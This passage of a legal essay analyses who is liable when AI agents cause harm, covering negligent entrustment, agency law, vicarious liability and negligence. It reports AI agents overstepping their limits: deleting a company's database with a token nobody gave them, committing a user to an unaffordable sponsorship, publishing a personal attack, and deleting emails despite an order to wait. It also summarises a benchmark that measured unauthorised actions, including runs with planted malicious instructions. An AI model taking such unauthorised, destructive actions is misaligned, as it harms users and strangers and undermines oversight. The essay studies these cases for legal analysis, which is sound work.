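Denise's father still lost, because the court found that she was old enough to be negligent and had been negligent. Justice Bloodworth, who agreed only with the outcome, objected that the new rule could make a careless lender liable for harm done by a borrower who had done nothing wrong. The rule would help someone suing over an AI agent, because they would not have to prove that the agent was at fault. The court had only human recipients in mind, so a judge would still have to extend the doctrine to software.

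PocketOS also may not have entrusted the token to anyone, since nobody gave it to the agent. Viorst knows of no Colorado decision that directly addresses whether giving someone access to a dangerous thing counts as entrusting it, but several imply that leaving one where an unfit person will probably find it is enough. In a 1920 case, an eight-year-old shot someone with a rifle that his father had done nothing to keep out of reach, and the Colorado Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the father. A token in a readable file is similar, but the father presumably knew what a rifle could do, while PocketOS, by Crane's account, did not know how much access its token gave. So even if PocketOS had good reason to distrust the agent, it may have had no reason to think this token was dangerous.

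What deployers have reason to know about agents in general is changing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (April 2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, so its user cannot always foresee them. It expects negligence claims against users to become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) argues that a deployer already "knows or ought to know" of such harm, given the published incidents of agents taking unauthorised and irreversible steps.

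The Restatement's "notoriously incompetent" class gives this publicity some legal weight, because a supplier who knows the reputation of the class can be liable without having evidence about the individual. But "ought to know" is closer to the standard in section 308 than to the one in section 390. Under section 390, a deployer who had read nothing about such incidents might escape liability while a better-informed one would be liable, which is an unattractive result. Notoriety is also a crude test for software that developers replace every few months. Measured rates of agents exceeding their authority would be better evidence.

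Skill doesn't make someone fit to be given a dangerous tool, as the driver with the three-hour bet shows. Likewise, an agent can be an expert programmer and still use a key that nobody offered it. Fitness also depends on the tool. An agent could be fit to edit code on a test system and unfit to hold a key to the live one. A deployer would then have to decide only whether the agent is safe with the credential it is being given, not whether it is trustworthy in general.

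An agent's skill makes it harder to prove that the deployer knew the agent was unfit, since months of good work are a reason to expect more. The law firm Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds* presents the April deletion as the story of a company whose technology and legal teams had reviewed its AI system, which then ran for months without incident. A deployer with that history would have a decent defense under section 390.

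### The agent as the dangerous tool

If the agent is the tool, the recipient is a person and the doctrine applies in its ordinary form. Suppose a hotel gives a new receptionist an agent that can change every booking and issue refunds, but provides no training. The Restatement's commentary expressly covers recipients who lack the training and experience they need. Section 308 refers to things and activities, so it mostly avoids the objection that software is not a chattel, particularly when the customer only rents access to it.

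Negligent entrustment may still add little when the recipient is an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer can already owe compensation for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer was not at fault. Viorst reports that in Colorado, once an employer admits vicarious liability, the victim cannot add a claim for negligent entrustment.

Unlike a car dealer, who loses control of the car when the customer drives away, an AI vendor that runs an agent on its own computers can suspend the customer's account at any time. It may therefore have the right of control that some courts require. It can also learn a great deal about the customer after the sale.

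A lawsuit against OpenAI relies on both of these facts. The first claim in Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is negligent entrustment. Doe alleges that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT to generate fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated safety system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored the account the next day. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. The company allegedly replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", then left his access unchanged. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

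These are allegations, and OpenAI's account is different. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the company says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked while the case continued and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, but did not rule on whether the entrustment claim is valid. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* describes a second suit with the same type of claim, brought by the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University.

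No court appears to have applied negligent entrustment to an AI agent, either as the unfit user or as the tool. The two suits against OpenAI are the closest examples, but both concern an allegedly dangerous person and conversations with a chatbot, not what an agent did with a credential.

### How much a vendor has to know

The FTC brought a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, under the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which a company can break by giving others the means to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) concerns what a vendor knows about its customers. Ferguson argued that by the same reasoning, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable. The complaint identified no false review published with Rytr's help.

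Ferguson allowed an exception for a supplier that "knows, or has reason to know" of the intended misuse, which is the same standard as in section 390. Ferguson's example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew the company was using the name to mislead buyers, and did nothing to stop it.

The FTC applied the same test when it reversed itself, by a 2–0 vote, in December 2025. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* acknowledged an allegation that some customers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. But the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should be treated as knowing, that anyone used them to deceive. Heavy use of a tool was therefore not enough for this commission to hold its provider responsible. Doe's case looks much stronger on this point, because she alleges that OpenAI had an internal alarm and a direct warning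 about one named customer.

The reversal is only modest evidence of how a court would decide an entrustment claim. It concerned consumer protection law, and the FTC was carrying out a White House plan to remove burdens on AI companies. More importantly, it dealt with customers who might want to deceive people, whereas Crane did not want to delete anything. When a well-meaning customer's agent does harm, the vendor can learn nothing useful from the customer's intentions, so the important question is how much the vendor knew about its own product.

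PocketOS was in much the same position as the student with the lawn mower. It was a software company buying a tool for writing software, and Anysphere had no obvious reason to doubt its competence. The comparison is less favorable to Railway. The student lost partly because the danger was obvious, but few people would guess that a token created for managing web domains could also delete a database. However, a claim about that danger would be that Railway failed to warn its customer, which has little to do with PocketOS's fitness.

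### When the loss is only money

Section 390 covers physical harm, and Viorst concludes that some physical injury appears to be essential in Colorado, although a victim can also claim for the emotional effects of that injury. Most of the harm that AI agents do is not physical. The rental firms lost a day's work. Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to a sponsorship he could not afford. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it. Even Doe's entrustment claim lists emotional distress and damage to her reputation and her personal and professional life.

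If a court counts damaged property as physical harm, the grower whose greenhouse plants froze could bring a claim, and so could the owner of a machine that an agent ran until it broke. A court might also treat erased data as damaged property, but that is harder to argue, especially when the hosting company later restores the data.

A plaintiff could rely on section 308 instead, since it refers to "harm" without the word "physical". That would help only in a court willing to apply section 308 separately, and even that court might want to keep the limit to physical harm, because a car crash injures a few people, while a deleted database can cost thousands of customers money, and their customers in turn. Many American courts restrict ordinary negligence claims for purely financial loss for much the same reason. They tend to leave such losses to contracts, in which the parties can agree a price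 for the risk. PocketOS's customers presumably had contracts with it, but a stranger whose account an agent emptied would not.

### Keeping a dangerous animal

Animals raise a similar problem, because they can do harm that nobody ordered and they are not legal persons. The common law can hold their keepers liable without treating the animals as negligent servants. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable if it hurts someone, meaning the keeper must pay however careful they were. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular animal was unusually dangerous. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence.

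Liability for harm done by animals is a better model than entrustment for an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the victim need not show that the animal was at fault or that anyone handed it anything. But it is hard to decide whether an agent is more like a tiger, whose keeper is strictly liable, or a dog, whose keeper's liability usually depends on what the keeper knew. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful, which suggests that an agent would be treated more like a dog.

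The comparison also puts the burden on the wrong party in some cases. A dog's owner usually knows its habits better than the breeder does, but a developer that has tested an agent on thousands of tasks may know far more about its behavior than a small firm that started using it last week. A deployer can also often remove most of the danger from an agent in a few minutes, for example by changing a password, but a dog can't be made safe that way.

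### Ordinary negligence as a substitute

A plaintiff can argue that it was careless to give this agent this access without calling it "entrustment". The plaintiff would lose little, since negligent entrustment is already part of negligence law. In *Vince v. Wilson*, the Vermont Supreme Court treated the supplier's relationship to the car as only one factor in deciding whether the supplier had been negligent. On that approach, it doesn't matter whether the agent is a person, whether a token is a chattel or whether anyone formally handed it over. The plaintiff can also complain of problems unrelated to handing over a tool, such as PocketOS's old backup or the lack of a delay before deletion.

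Courts could also borrow from the law on hiring. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that a company could be liable for negligent selection if it took too little care in choosing an AI agent. If that agent then picked other agents to do parts of the work, a claim for negligent supervision would probably fit better. The hiring rules are useful because they raise the question of whether the company should have used a different agent or none, which entrustment tends to miss. But courts developed these rules for human workers, so the objection about legal persons applies here too.

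Ordinary negligence is also hard for victims to prove. They must show what a careful company would have done, and Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts need not always look inside an AI system to find fault. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. That inference is easy because everyone knows cars must stop at red lights. Fewer people would agree on what a small company must do before it lets a coding agent read its files.

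The choice between the two doctrines matters most when the person who granted access knew nothing but could easily have found out. Suppose the landlord with the heating agent had received no warning letter, but could have tried the login and discovered within five minutes that it also opened the greenhouse's controls. Under section 390, the landlord would have a good defence, because the landlord had no reason to know of any danger and the section imposes no duty to investigate. In an ordinary negligence case, the grower could ask the jury whether a careful landlord would have tried the login.

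## Treating the AI system as an employee or agent

In a claim for negligent entrustment or ordinary negligence, the grower has to show that the landlord was careless. But if a caretaker employed by the landlord had carelessly turned off the greenhouse's heating, the landlord would have to pay for the harm even if the landlord had chosen and trained the caretaker well. Some legal scholars want to apply this rule, or a similar one, to AI agents.

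### How one person answers for another

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A lawyer who settles a case for a client is an agent, and so is a shop assistant who sells the owner's goods.

Principals must honour contracts that their agents make with actual authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked for and whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other carriers charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the job was urgent and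 the boss gave no other directions, but probably would not have had authority to charter a plane.

Apparent authority protects outsiders when the principal's own words or conduct lead them to reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to make a deal, even if the principal has privately forbidden it. Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, gives the example of an AI agent that writes messages for an insurance claims adjuster. It misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The insurer never wanted to make that offer, but the claimant had little reason to doubt it. Desai and Riedl point out that without such rules, principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the rest, and nobody could rely on an agent.

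Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for injuries caused by wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job. Under this rule, a landlord who employs a caretaker would have to pay for injuries caused by the caretaker's mistake at work.

There are two important exceptions. The first is known as "frolic and detour". An employer probably has to pay if a delivery driver hits a cyclist on a detour of two streets for a sandwich, but probably not if the driver was on a frolic, such as taking the van to the coast to visit friends. The second exception covers independent contractors, whom a client hires to produce a result by their own methods. A homeowner doesn't usually have to pay when a roofing firm drops a tile on a neighbour's car. In both cases the victim can still sue the driver or the roofing firm.

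### Carrying the rules over to software

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) would apply the employer's rule to AI almost unchanged. Lior compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" human agent, one who could not pay court-awarded damages. The victim would claim from the human principal, who would be strictly liable. Lior borrows law professor Jack Balkin's example of a rabbi who brings a golem (a clay figure from Jewish legend) to life and is responsible for the damage it does. Victims can do little to protect themselves from somebody else's AI system, while its principal can take precautions, buy insurance or use the system less.

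Lior accepts that the principal might be whoever created, owned or dispatched the system. The analogy is therefore a stronger argument that some human should pay than that any particular human should. In the PocketOS deletion, the rental firms could argue that PocketOS was the principal because it put the agent to work, and PocketOS could argue that the principal was Anysphere, which built the agent.

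Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, and software can't commit one. To address this, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI systems by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and presuming that a system intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human with software.

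This could change the result for PocketOS. An engineer who deleted a storage volume without checking which environment used it would be careless. If a court judged the agent by the same standard and treated PocketOS as its employer, the rental firms could win even though nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. That ignorance would be a good defence to an entrustment claim.

But Ayres and Balkin also write that holding AI to such standards means requiring reasonable care from the people who design and use it. When they discuss a chatbot that accuses a real person of invented crimes, they ask whether its designers took enough care in training and testing it. On that reading, PocketOS would be liable only for its own carelessness, as in ordinary negligence. Their essay supports both readings, and a court would have to choose between them.

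Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate AI agents with human agents, because the legal relationship between principal and agent requires consent, which software can't give. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a human agent may hide information from the principal or claim more authority than the principal gave, and the law uses penalties to discourage this. Developers can instead build software that reports to its user, and a seller's website can check whom a program is buying for and how much it may spend. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to follow something like an agent's duty of loyalty, which requires putting the principal's interests first. These measures might prevent many disputes, but courts would still need a rule for the rest.

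### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao sorts interactions with AI agents into pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and matches each with an existing legal rule. Joint planning has two forms, depending on whether the person or the AI sets the direction.

| Type | Example | Legal rule | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | A text editor | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
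| Joint planning: the person sets a goal and the agent picks the means | The Davos sponsorship | The test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, and the user if they approved the means |
| Joint planning: the person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The lawyers if the product warned them, or the developer if it hid the uncertainty |
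| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

Yao would have courts use the agent's log to classify the step that caused the harm. If a chain of smaller goals connects that step to what the user asked for, the step counts as joint planning, even if the user never authorised it. If the agent took up a new aim, the step counts as drift. One incident can include both. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had set it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, which is joint planning. Yao thinks the interaction moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack.

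The frolic rule doesn't fit AI agents well. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private purposes, such as visiting friends at the coast, but agents tend to do damage while pursuing the task they were given. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested this by asking an agent to build a small web server and introducing faults such as missing software and file permission errors. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. The experiment covered only one task, and the faults gave the agent little reason to pursue another goal, so it is weak evidence about a companion chatbot that talks to someone for months. But it does suggest that the frolic exception would seldom free users from liability for an agent that runs errands or writes code.

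A more serious problem with Yao's rule for joint planning is that Gervais and Nay draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that the user sets only a goal. Yao compares this user to the homeowner who hires a roofing firm, so the user normally isn't liable for the agent's methods. Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how the agent uses it. They compare a broad prompt to a broad job description, which increases the number of acts for which an employer is liable.

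Gervais and Nay seem to have the better argument when a stranger gets hurt. A roofing firm is a separate business with its own money and perhaps insurance, and an AI agent has neither. Users can often interrupt an agent, change its instructions or cut off its access, which looks more like an employer's control than a homeowner's control over a roofer. Yao's rule could also reward vagueness, because a user who gave a one-line instruction and left the agent unsupervised might be safer from liability than one who checked every message. Yao partly addresses this by letting courts assign some fault to users who knowingly allow an agent to act without confirmation.

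### Whether Heyneman owed the organisers the money

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings in Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The tests for whether a worker is a contractor or was on a frolic mainly decide who pays for injuries. Whether Heyneman owed the organisers this money depends on the agent's authority to make the deal for him.

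The person who asked the AI system for meetings probably gave it no actual authority to spend $31,000. A reasonable assistant would not take a request for meetings as permission to spend that much without checking first. The assistant who chose FedEx, by contrast, spent an extra $75 on something the boss had plainly asked for.

Accounts of the deal differ slightly, however. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes it as a speaking slot for $30,000, while Yao describes a corporate sponsorship. Both rely on the same *New York Times* report. If the agent bought exactly what Heyneman had asked for, the organisers could more easily argue that he had authorised it, although the price would still weaken their case considerably. The wording of his request matters too. Andrew Lee, founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems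 can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. An instruction to get a slot at any cost, for example, would help the organisers.

Apparent authority is harder to assess. It depends on what Heyneman led the Swiss businessman to believe, since an agent can't acquire authority merely by claiming to have it. But Heyneman let the software send messages in his name. If they looked as though he had written them himself, the businessman could argue that Heyneman had personally accepted the deal. American contract law generally goes by what someone's words and conduct reasonably convey. Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which the court held a man to a signed agreement to sell his farm, although he later said he had been joking. Heyneman's position would be stronger if the businessman knew he was negotiating with software, because it would then have been sensible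 to check such a large promise with a human.

Heyneman could not get out of the deal just by saying he was asleep. American statutes on electronic transactions recognise contracts made by automated systems. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which a contract can be valid "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the systems did. But Gervais and Nay explain that such a contract also depends on whether the system stayed within what its user had authorised. Heyneman's best argument would therefore be that he had never authorised a purchase of this size.

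All of this assumes that American rules apply. A dispute with a Swiss businessman over an event in Switzerland might well fall under Swiss law.

The nearly 4,000 euros that Heyneman eventually paid to attend doesn't settle the question either. Principals who later approve an unauthorised deal usually have to honour it, but such a small payment looks more like a compromise than approval of the sponsorship.

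If Heyneman did not owe the money, the organisers might have been able to claim from a human agent for exceeding their authority, but they can't claim anything from software. That may not have cost them much, since they could try to sell the sponsorship to somebody else. A supplier who had already delivered goods would be in a worse position.

The case also shows a limit of Desai and Riedl's technical approach. They argue that an AI agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation, so sellers' systems can block many bad purchases. Here the agent got that cooperation by negotiating with a person. A businessman answering friendly messages may not think to ask for proof of a spending limit, which a website can require before it accepts an order.

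### Whether the developer owed Heyneman anything

Any claim Heyneman has against Tasklet is separate from what he owes the organisers. He might owe them the full 24,000 francs and have a good claim against Tasklet, or owe them nothing and still want his 4,000 euros back.

Yao thinks the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

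He would face some practical difficulties. His loss was purely financial, so an American court might well treat it as a matter for his contract with Tasklet. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which state that the software isn't guaranteed to work perfectly. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of Taskade, a different company from Tasklet, make users responsible for reviewing the AI's output before relying on it. They also cap the company's liability and send most disputes to individual arbitration, which takes place outside the courts. The *Platform Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes coding agents, hold customers responsible for all uses of its services.

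A duty to review output makes sense for a program that drafts letters, but much less sense for an agent that negotiates while its user is asleep. A judge or arbitrator might be reluctant to enforce the duty in the second case, but few people who have lost 4,000 euros would spend much on lawyers to find out.

Lee's remarks to CBS News could help either side. He called agents "fundamentally hard to trust" and said his company does not recommend them for shopping. Heyneman would have a weaker claim if Tasklet had told him this clearly in advance. Otherwise, he could argue that the company knew about the danger and should have made the agent ask before promising money. Lee spoke after the incident, so his remarks do not show what Tasklet had told Heyneman. Heyneman would also have to prove a loss, and he may not have suffered one if he would have paid 4,000 euros to attend anyway.

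Some companies may make these lawsuits unnecessary. CBS News reports that American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error, if they use particular agents. This would help with a mistaken card purchase, but probably not with a promise the agent made in messages.

### What an employee has that software lacks

A victim can sue a careless employee as well as the employer, but can't sue an AI system. This difference may matter little when the employer is liable, because an employee often can't afford to pay for a serious injury and the victim collects from the employer anyway. Lior's comparison of an AI system with a judgment-proof agent, one who can't pay damages, relies on this. The difference becomes important when the employer escapes liability. If an employee hits a cyclist while driving to the coast on a personal trip, for example,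 the cyclist may have no claim against the employer but can still sue the employee.

An employer can also dismiss an employee, and Desai and Riedl note that people who want to keep their positions will try to do what their principals want. Users can cancel a subscription to an AI agent, but only the developer worries about losing customers. That can still help, because the developer can improve the product, but it protects strangers less because they have no subscription to cancel.

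Finally, human agents have a duty to act with care, stay within their authority and put the principal's interests first. If they don't, the principal may be able to recover money from them. For someone who uses an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a claim against the developer, but the developer's terms may exclude most of that claim.

Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) recounts that President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has nothing to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) includes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, who writes that corporations, Hindu idols and even rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted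 and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position.

Courts have an easier task when the agent is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal court in July 2024 allowed a discrimination claim over software that screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday, the company supplying the software, could be the employer's agent. Li cites the case but wrongly describes the court as treating the AI system as the agent. Workday can hire lawyers, pay damages and change its product, so the case offers little support for treating software itself as an employee.

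### When the agent's departure frees the user

Under Yao's rule for drift, the user's liability ends once the agent abandons the user's plan, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. The victim must then find the developer, and the developer must be able to pay. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on its users' own computers. Li reports that its creator announced he was joining OpenAI and that the project would pass to an open-source foundation. Someone injured by an OpenClaw agent that drifted might have to sue that foundation, or try to hold the model's supplier responsible for software it didn't write. Yao acknowledges that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund may work better when the liable party can't pay.

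Strict attribution to the grantor would fill much of this gap. Whoever gave the agent its access would pay for the harm it did, whether or not it had departed from its task. The victim would not have to show whether a departure was minor (a "detour") or major (a "frolic"), or obtain logs that a defendant controls.

The rule also affects how often people use agents, which is one of Lior's reasons for strict liability. Suppose that each time a careful user runs an agent, there is a one in a thousand chance that it costs a stranger $5,000, an average loss of $5 per task. If the task saves the user only $2, it does more harm than good, but the user has a financial reason to stop only under strict liability, not under negligence. If the task saves $20, a strictly liable user can keep running the agent, compensate the occasional victim and still save money.

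The main objection is that this punishes careful users. A user might choose a well-tested agent, limit its access and keep good backups, and still have to pay because the developer released a faulty update overnight. Making that user pay would do little to improve the update. Lior raises a related problem with the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Lior argues that a safety driver can hardly be expected to react in a split second after a long and monotonous shift, so it is harder to hold the driver liable than the designer or manufacturer. Many people who supervise AI agents are in a similar position.

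Careful employers already have this duty, so "punishes" is too strong a word. But employers are usually made to pay because they profit from the work and can spread the cost through prices or insurance. Those reasons apply fairly well to a company like PocketOS but poorly to someone who wanted a few meetings in Davos. Insurance may also be hard to get at a reasonable price for now. Li warns that insurers have limited records of what agents did and why, and that an agent's behaviour can vary even on the same task.

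The case for strict attribution is therefore strongest when a business uses an agent for profit and the agent injures a stranger. The objection about faulty updates would be much weaker if the business could recover the damages it paid from the developer, but a contract like Taskade's could limit that recovery.

Strict attribution also fails if the grantor has no money. Gervais and Nay write that several American states already allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The owners of such a company normally risk only what they put in, so if the company gave an agent its credentials and had no money, the victim could win the case and still collect nothing. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the company to carry insurance before its agents deal with the public, much as drivers must before they drive on the road.

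## What a person who grants access should foresee and guard against

Under existing law, someone who sues a grantor over harm done by an agent will usually have to prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The landlord whose agent turned off the heating in the greenhouse next door could face such a claim, because trying the login for five minutes would have revealed the problem.

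### The four steps of a negligence claim

The grower who lost the plants would have to establish four things:

1. **Duty.** The landlord owed the grower a duty to take care.
2. **Breach.** The landlord took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. **Causation.** That carelessness led to the harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind.
4. **Loss.** The grower suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

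A duty of care is easy to establish when an AI agent injures someone or damages their property, because people generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that using an AI agent does not in itself raise the standard of care. For other kinds of harm, the duty depends on the user's relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient.

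When the harm is purely financial, a stranger's claim often fails at this first step because the two sides had no special relationship. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the market, and someone who buys shares because of them loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should make an exception for developers who carelessly release a model that behaves like a fraudster, and notes that New York's highest court recently let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The argument is mainly about developers, since the company that trained an agent has a stronger connection to its tendency to deceive people than a small business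 that lets it send emails.

A claim against a plainly careless grantor can still fail if the carelessness did not cause the harm. If the landlord kept no record of what the agent did, that may have been careless, but it did not cause the harm to the plants, because a record would not have kept them warm.

### Whether anyone can foresee what an agent will do

Some scholars doubt that negligence can work for AI. As Herbosch summarizes their argument, people who use an AI system often can't tell how it reaches its outputs, so they can't foresee the harm it might do or judge whether relying on it is careless. The argument has some force for agents, because a user who sets a goal may not know which of several hundred possible steps the agent will take, and it seems unfair to blame someone for not preventing an event that nobody could have described beforehand.

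Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, replies that the law does not require such a precise forecast. Lior considers harm from ordinary malfunctions foreseeable. The harder cases, in Lior's view, are what AI researchers call alignment failures, where a system pursues a goal other than the one people gave it. A particular alignment failure is very hard to predict, but experts regularly warn about such failures in general. Lior argues that a jury need only find that the harm came from the general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. If the law required more, companies and users could escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability of a technology they had chosen to use. Herbosch agrees that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable.

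The result depends heavily on how somebody describes the harm. The landlord's case can be described in at least four ways:

| What the landlord would have had to foresee | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| A fault in the manufacturer's system would let the agent turn off the greenhouse next door on a cold night | No, unless somebody had warned the landlord |
| The login would work on equipment outside the apartment block | Possibly, since a short trial would have shown it |
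| The agent would turn off heating that should have stayed on | Yes |
| The agent would do some kind of damage | Yes, but the same is true of almost any tool or worker |

The landlord's lawyer would choose the first description and the grower's lawyer the third. The jury has no formula for choosing between them. Lior notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later version of the American Law Institute's summary, leaves the choice to jurors' "judgment and common sense".

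Asking what the landlord should have done differently helps narrow the choice. Setting a minimum temperature for the apartments would have guarded against the third risk in the table, but it would have protected the tenants, not the plants. Trying the login would have guarded against the second risk and saved the plants. The second description is therefore the useful one. The case depends on whether a reasonable landlord would have tried the login despite a manual stating that it worked only for that block, and many jurors would probably say no.

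This also suggests a limit to Lior's argument. If it is enough to foresee "some kind of damage", then everything is foreseeable, and the only way to guard against it is not to use an agent. Lior goes nearly that far by calling catastrophic harm foreseeable on the basis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI system destroys the world while making paperclips. It is hard to see how that would help a landlord decide what precautions to take.

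Herbosch's argument has a different weakness. It relies partly on the claim that current AI systems perform only specific tasks, which makes their possible harms easy to identify. Herbosch accepts that the conclusion could change as agents become more autonomous, and the claim already fits poorly with an agent that writes code, answers email and makes purchases. But the grantor can still foresee harms by looking at what the access allows. If a credential can delete files, the agent could delete them, for whatever reason. This approach fails mainly when the credential allows more than the grantor has reason to think, as PocketOS says happened with its token.

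### How often agents exceed their authority

The grantor's knowledge on the day they granted access is what matters, and more is known now than a year ago. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers turned 44 public cases in which this had happened into tasks for an agent, then made 242 more tasks by changing details such as the setting or the stakes.

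Each task consists of an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that go beyond what the user authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. In a test run, the agent found the correct fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had authorised it to read the forum but not to post, so the researchers counted the run as both a success and an overstep.

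The study ran all 286 tasks on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

Several of the results bear on what a careful grantor would do:

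- Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a finished task is no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.
- The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Paying for more reasoning therefore did little overall.
- In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A grantor who worries only about hackers will miss much of the risk.
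- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest.

Forcing an agent to ask questions might help less than the gap in the last result suggests. The researchers allowed for differences between models, agent programs and subject areas, but agents may ask more often when a task's limits are obvious.

Agents overstepped in about one of every five of Zhang and colleagues' test tasks, but this does not support their conclusion that agents will overstep that often in the tasks people give them, because they built every test task around a situation that had led an agent to overstep, or a variation on one. They also left the forbidden action technically possible, and their simulated user answered questions but never stepped in unprompted.

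An invented figure shows how large the difference could be. If one everyday task in fifty put an agent in a situation like those in the test, and agents reacted the same way, they would overstep in about 0.4% of tasks. An agent given 20 tasks a day would then overstep roughly every two weeks. The real rate could be lower or considerably higher. The test counted only the actions on its lists and limited each run to five minutes, while an agent that works all night has many more chances to go wrong.

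The study is therefore good evidence that a grantor should expect some overstepping, but it doesn't reliably show how likely it is in any particular office. It could also help a company choose an agent, though the company would need to consider the agent program as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the agent programs and in 18.9% in the third.

A grantor's own experience with an agent can also mislead. In February, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent started deleting emails. The software had apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it compressed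 the emails to fit the model's input. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Several weeks of good behaviour justify confidence only if the next job resembles the earlier ones. The landlord's year without trouble is decent evidence about heating the same block through another winter, but it would be much weaker evidence if the landlord had just connected the agent to a second building.

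### When strangers can instruct the agent

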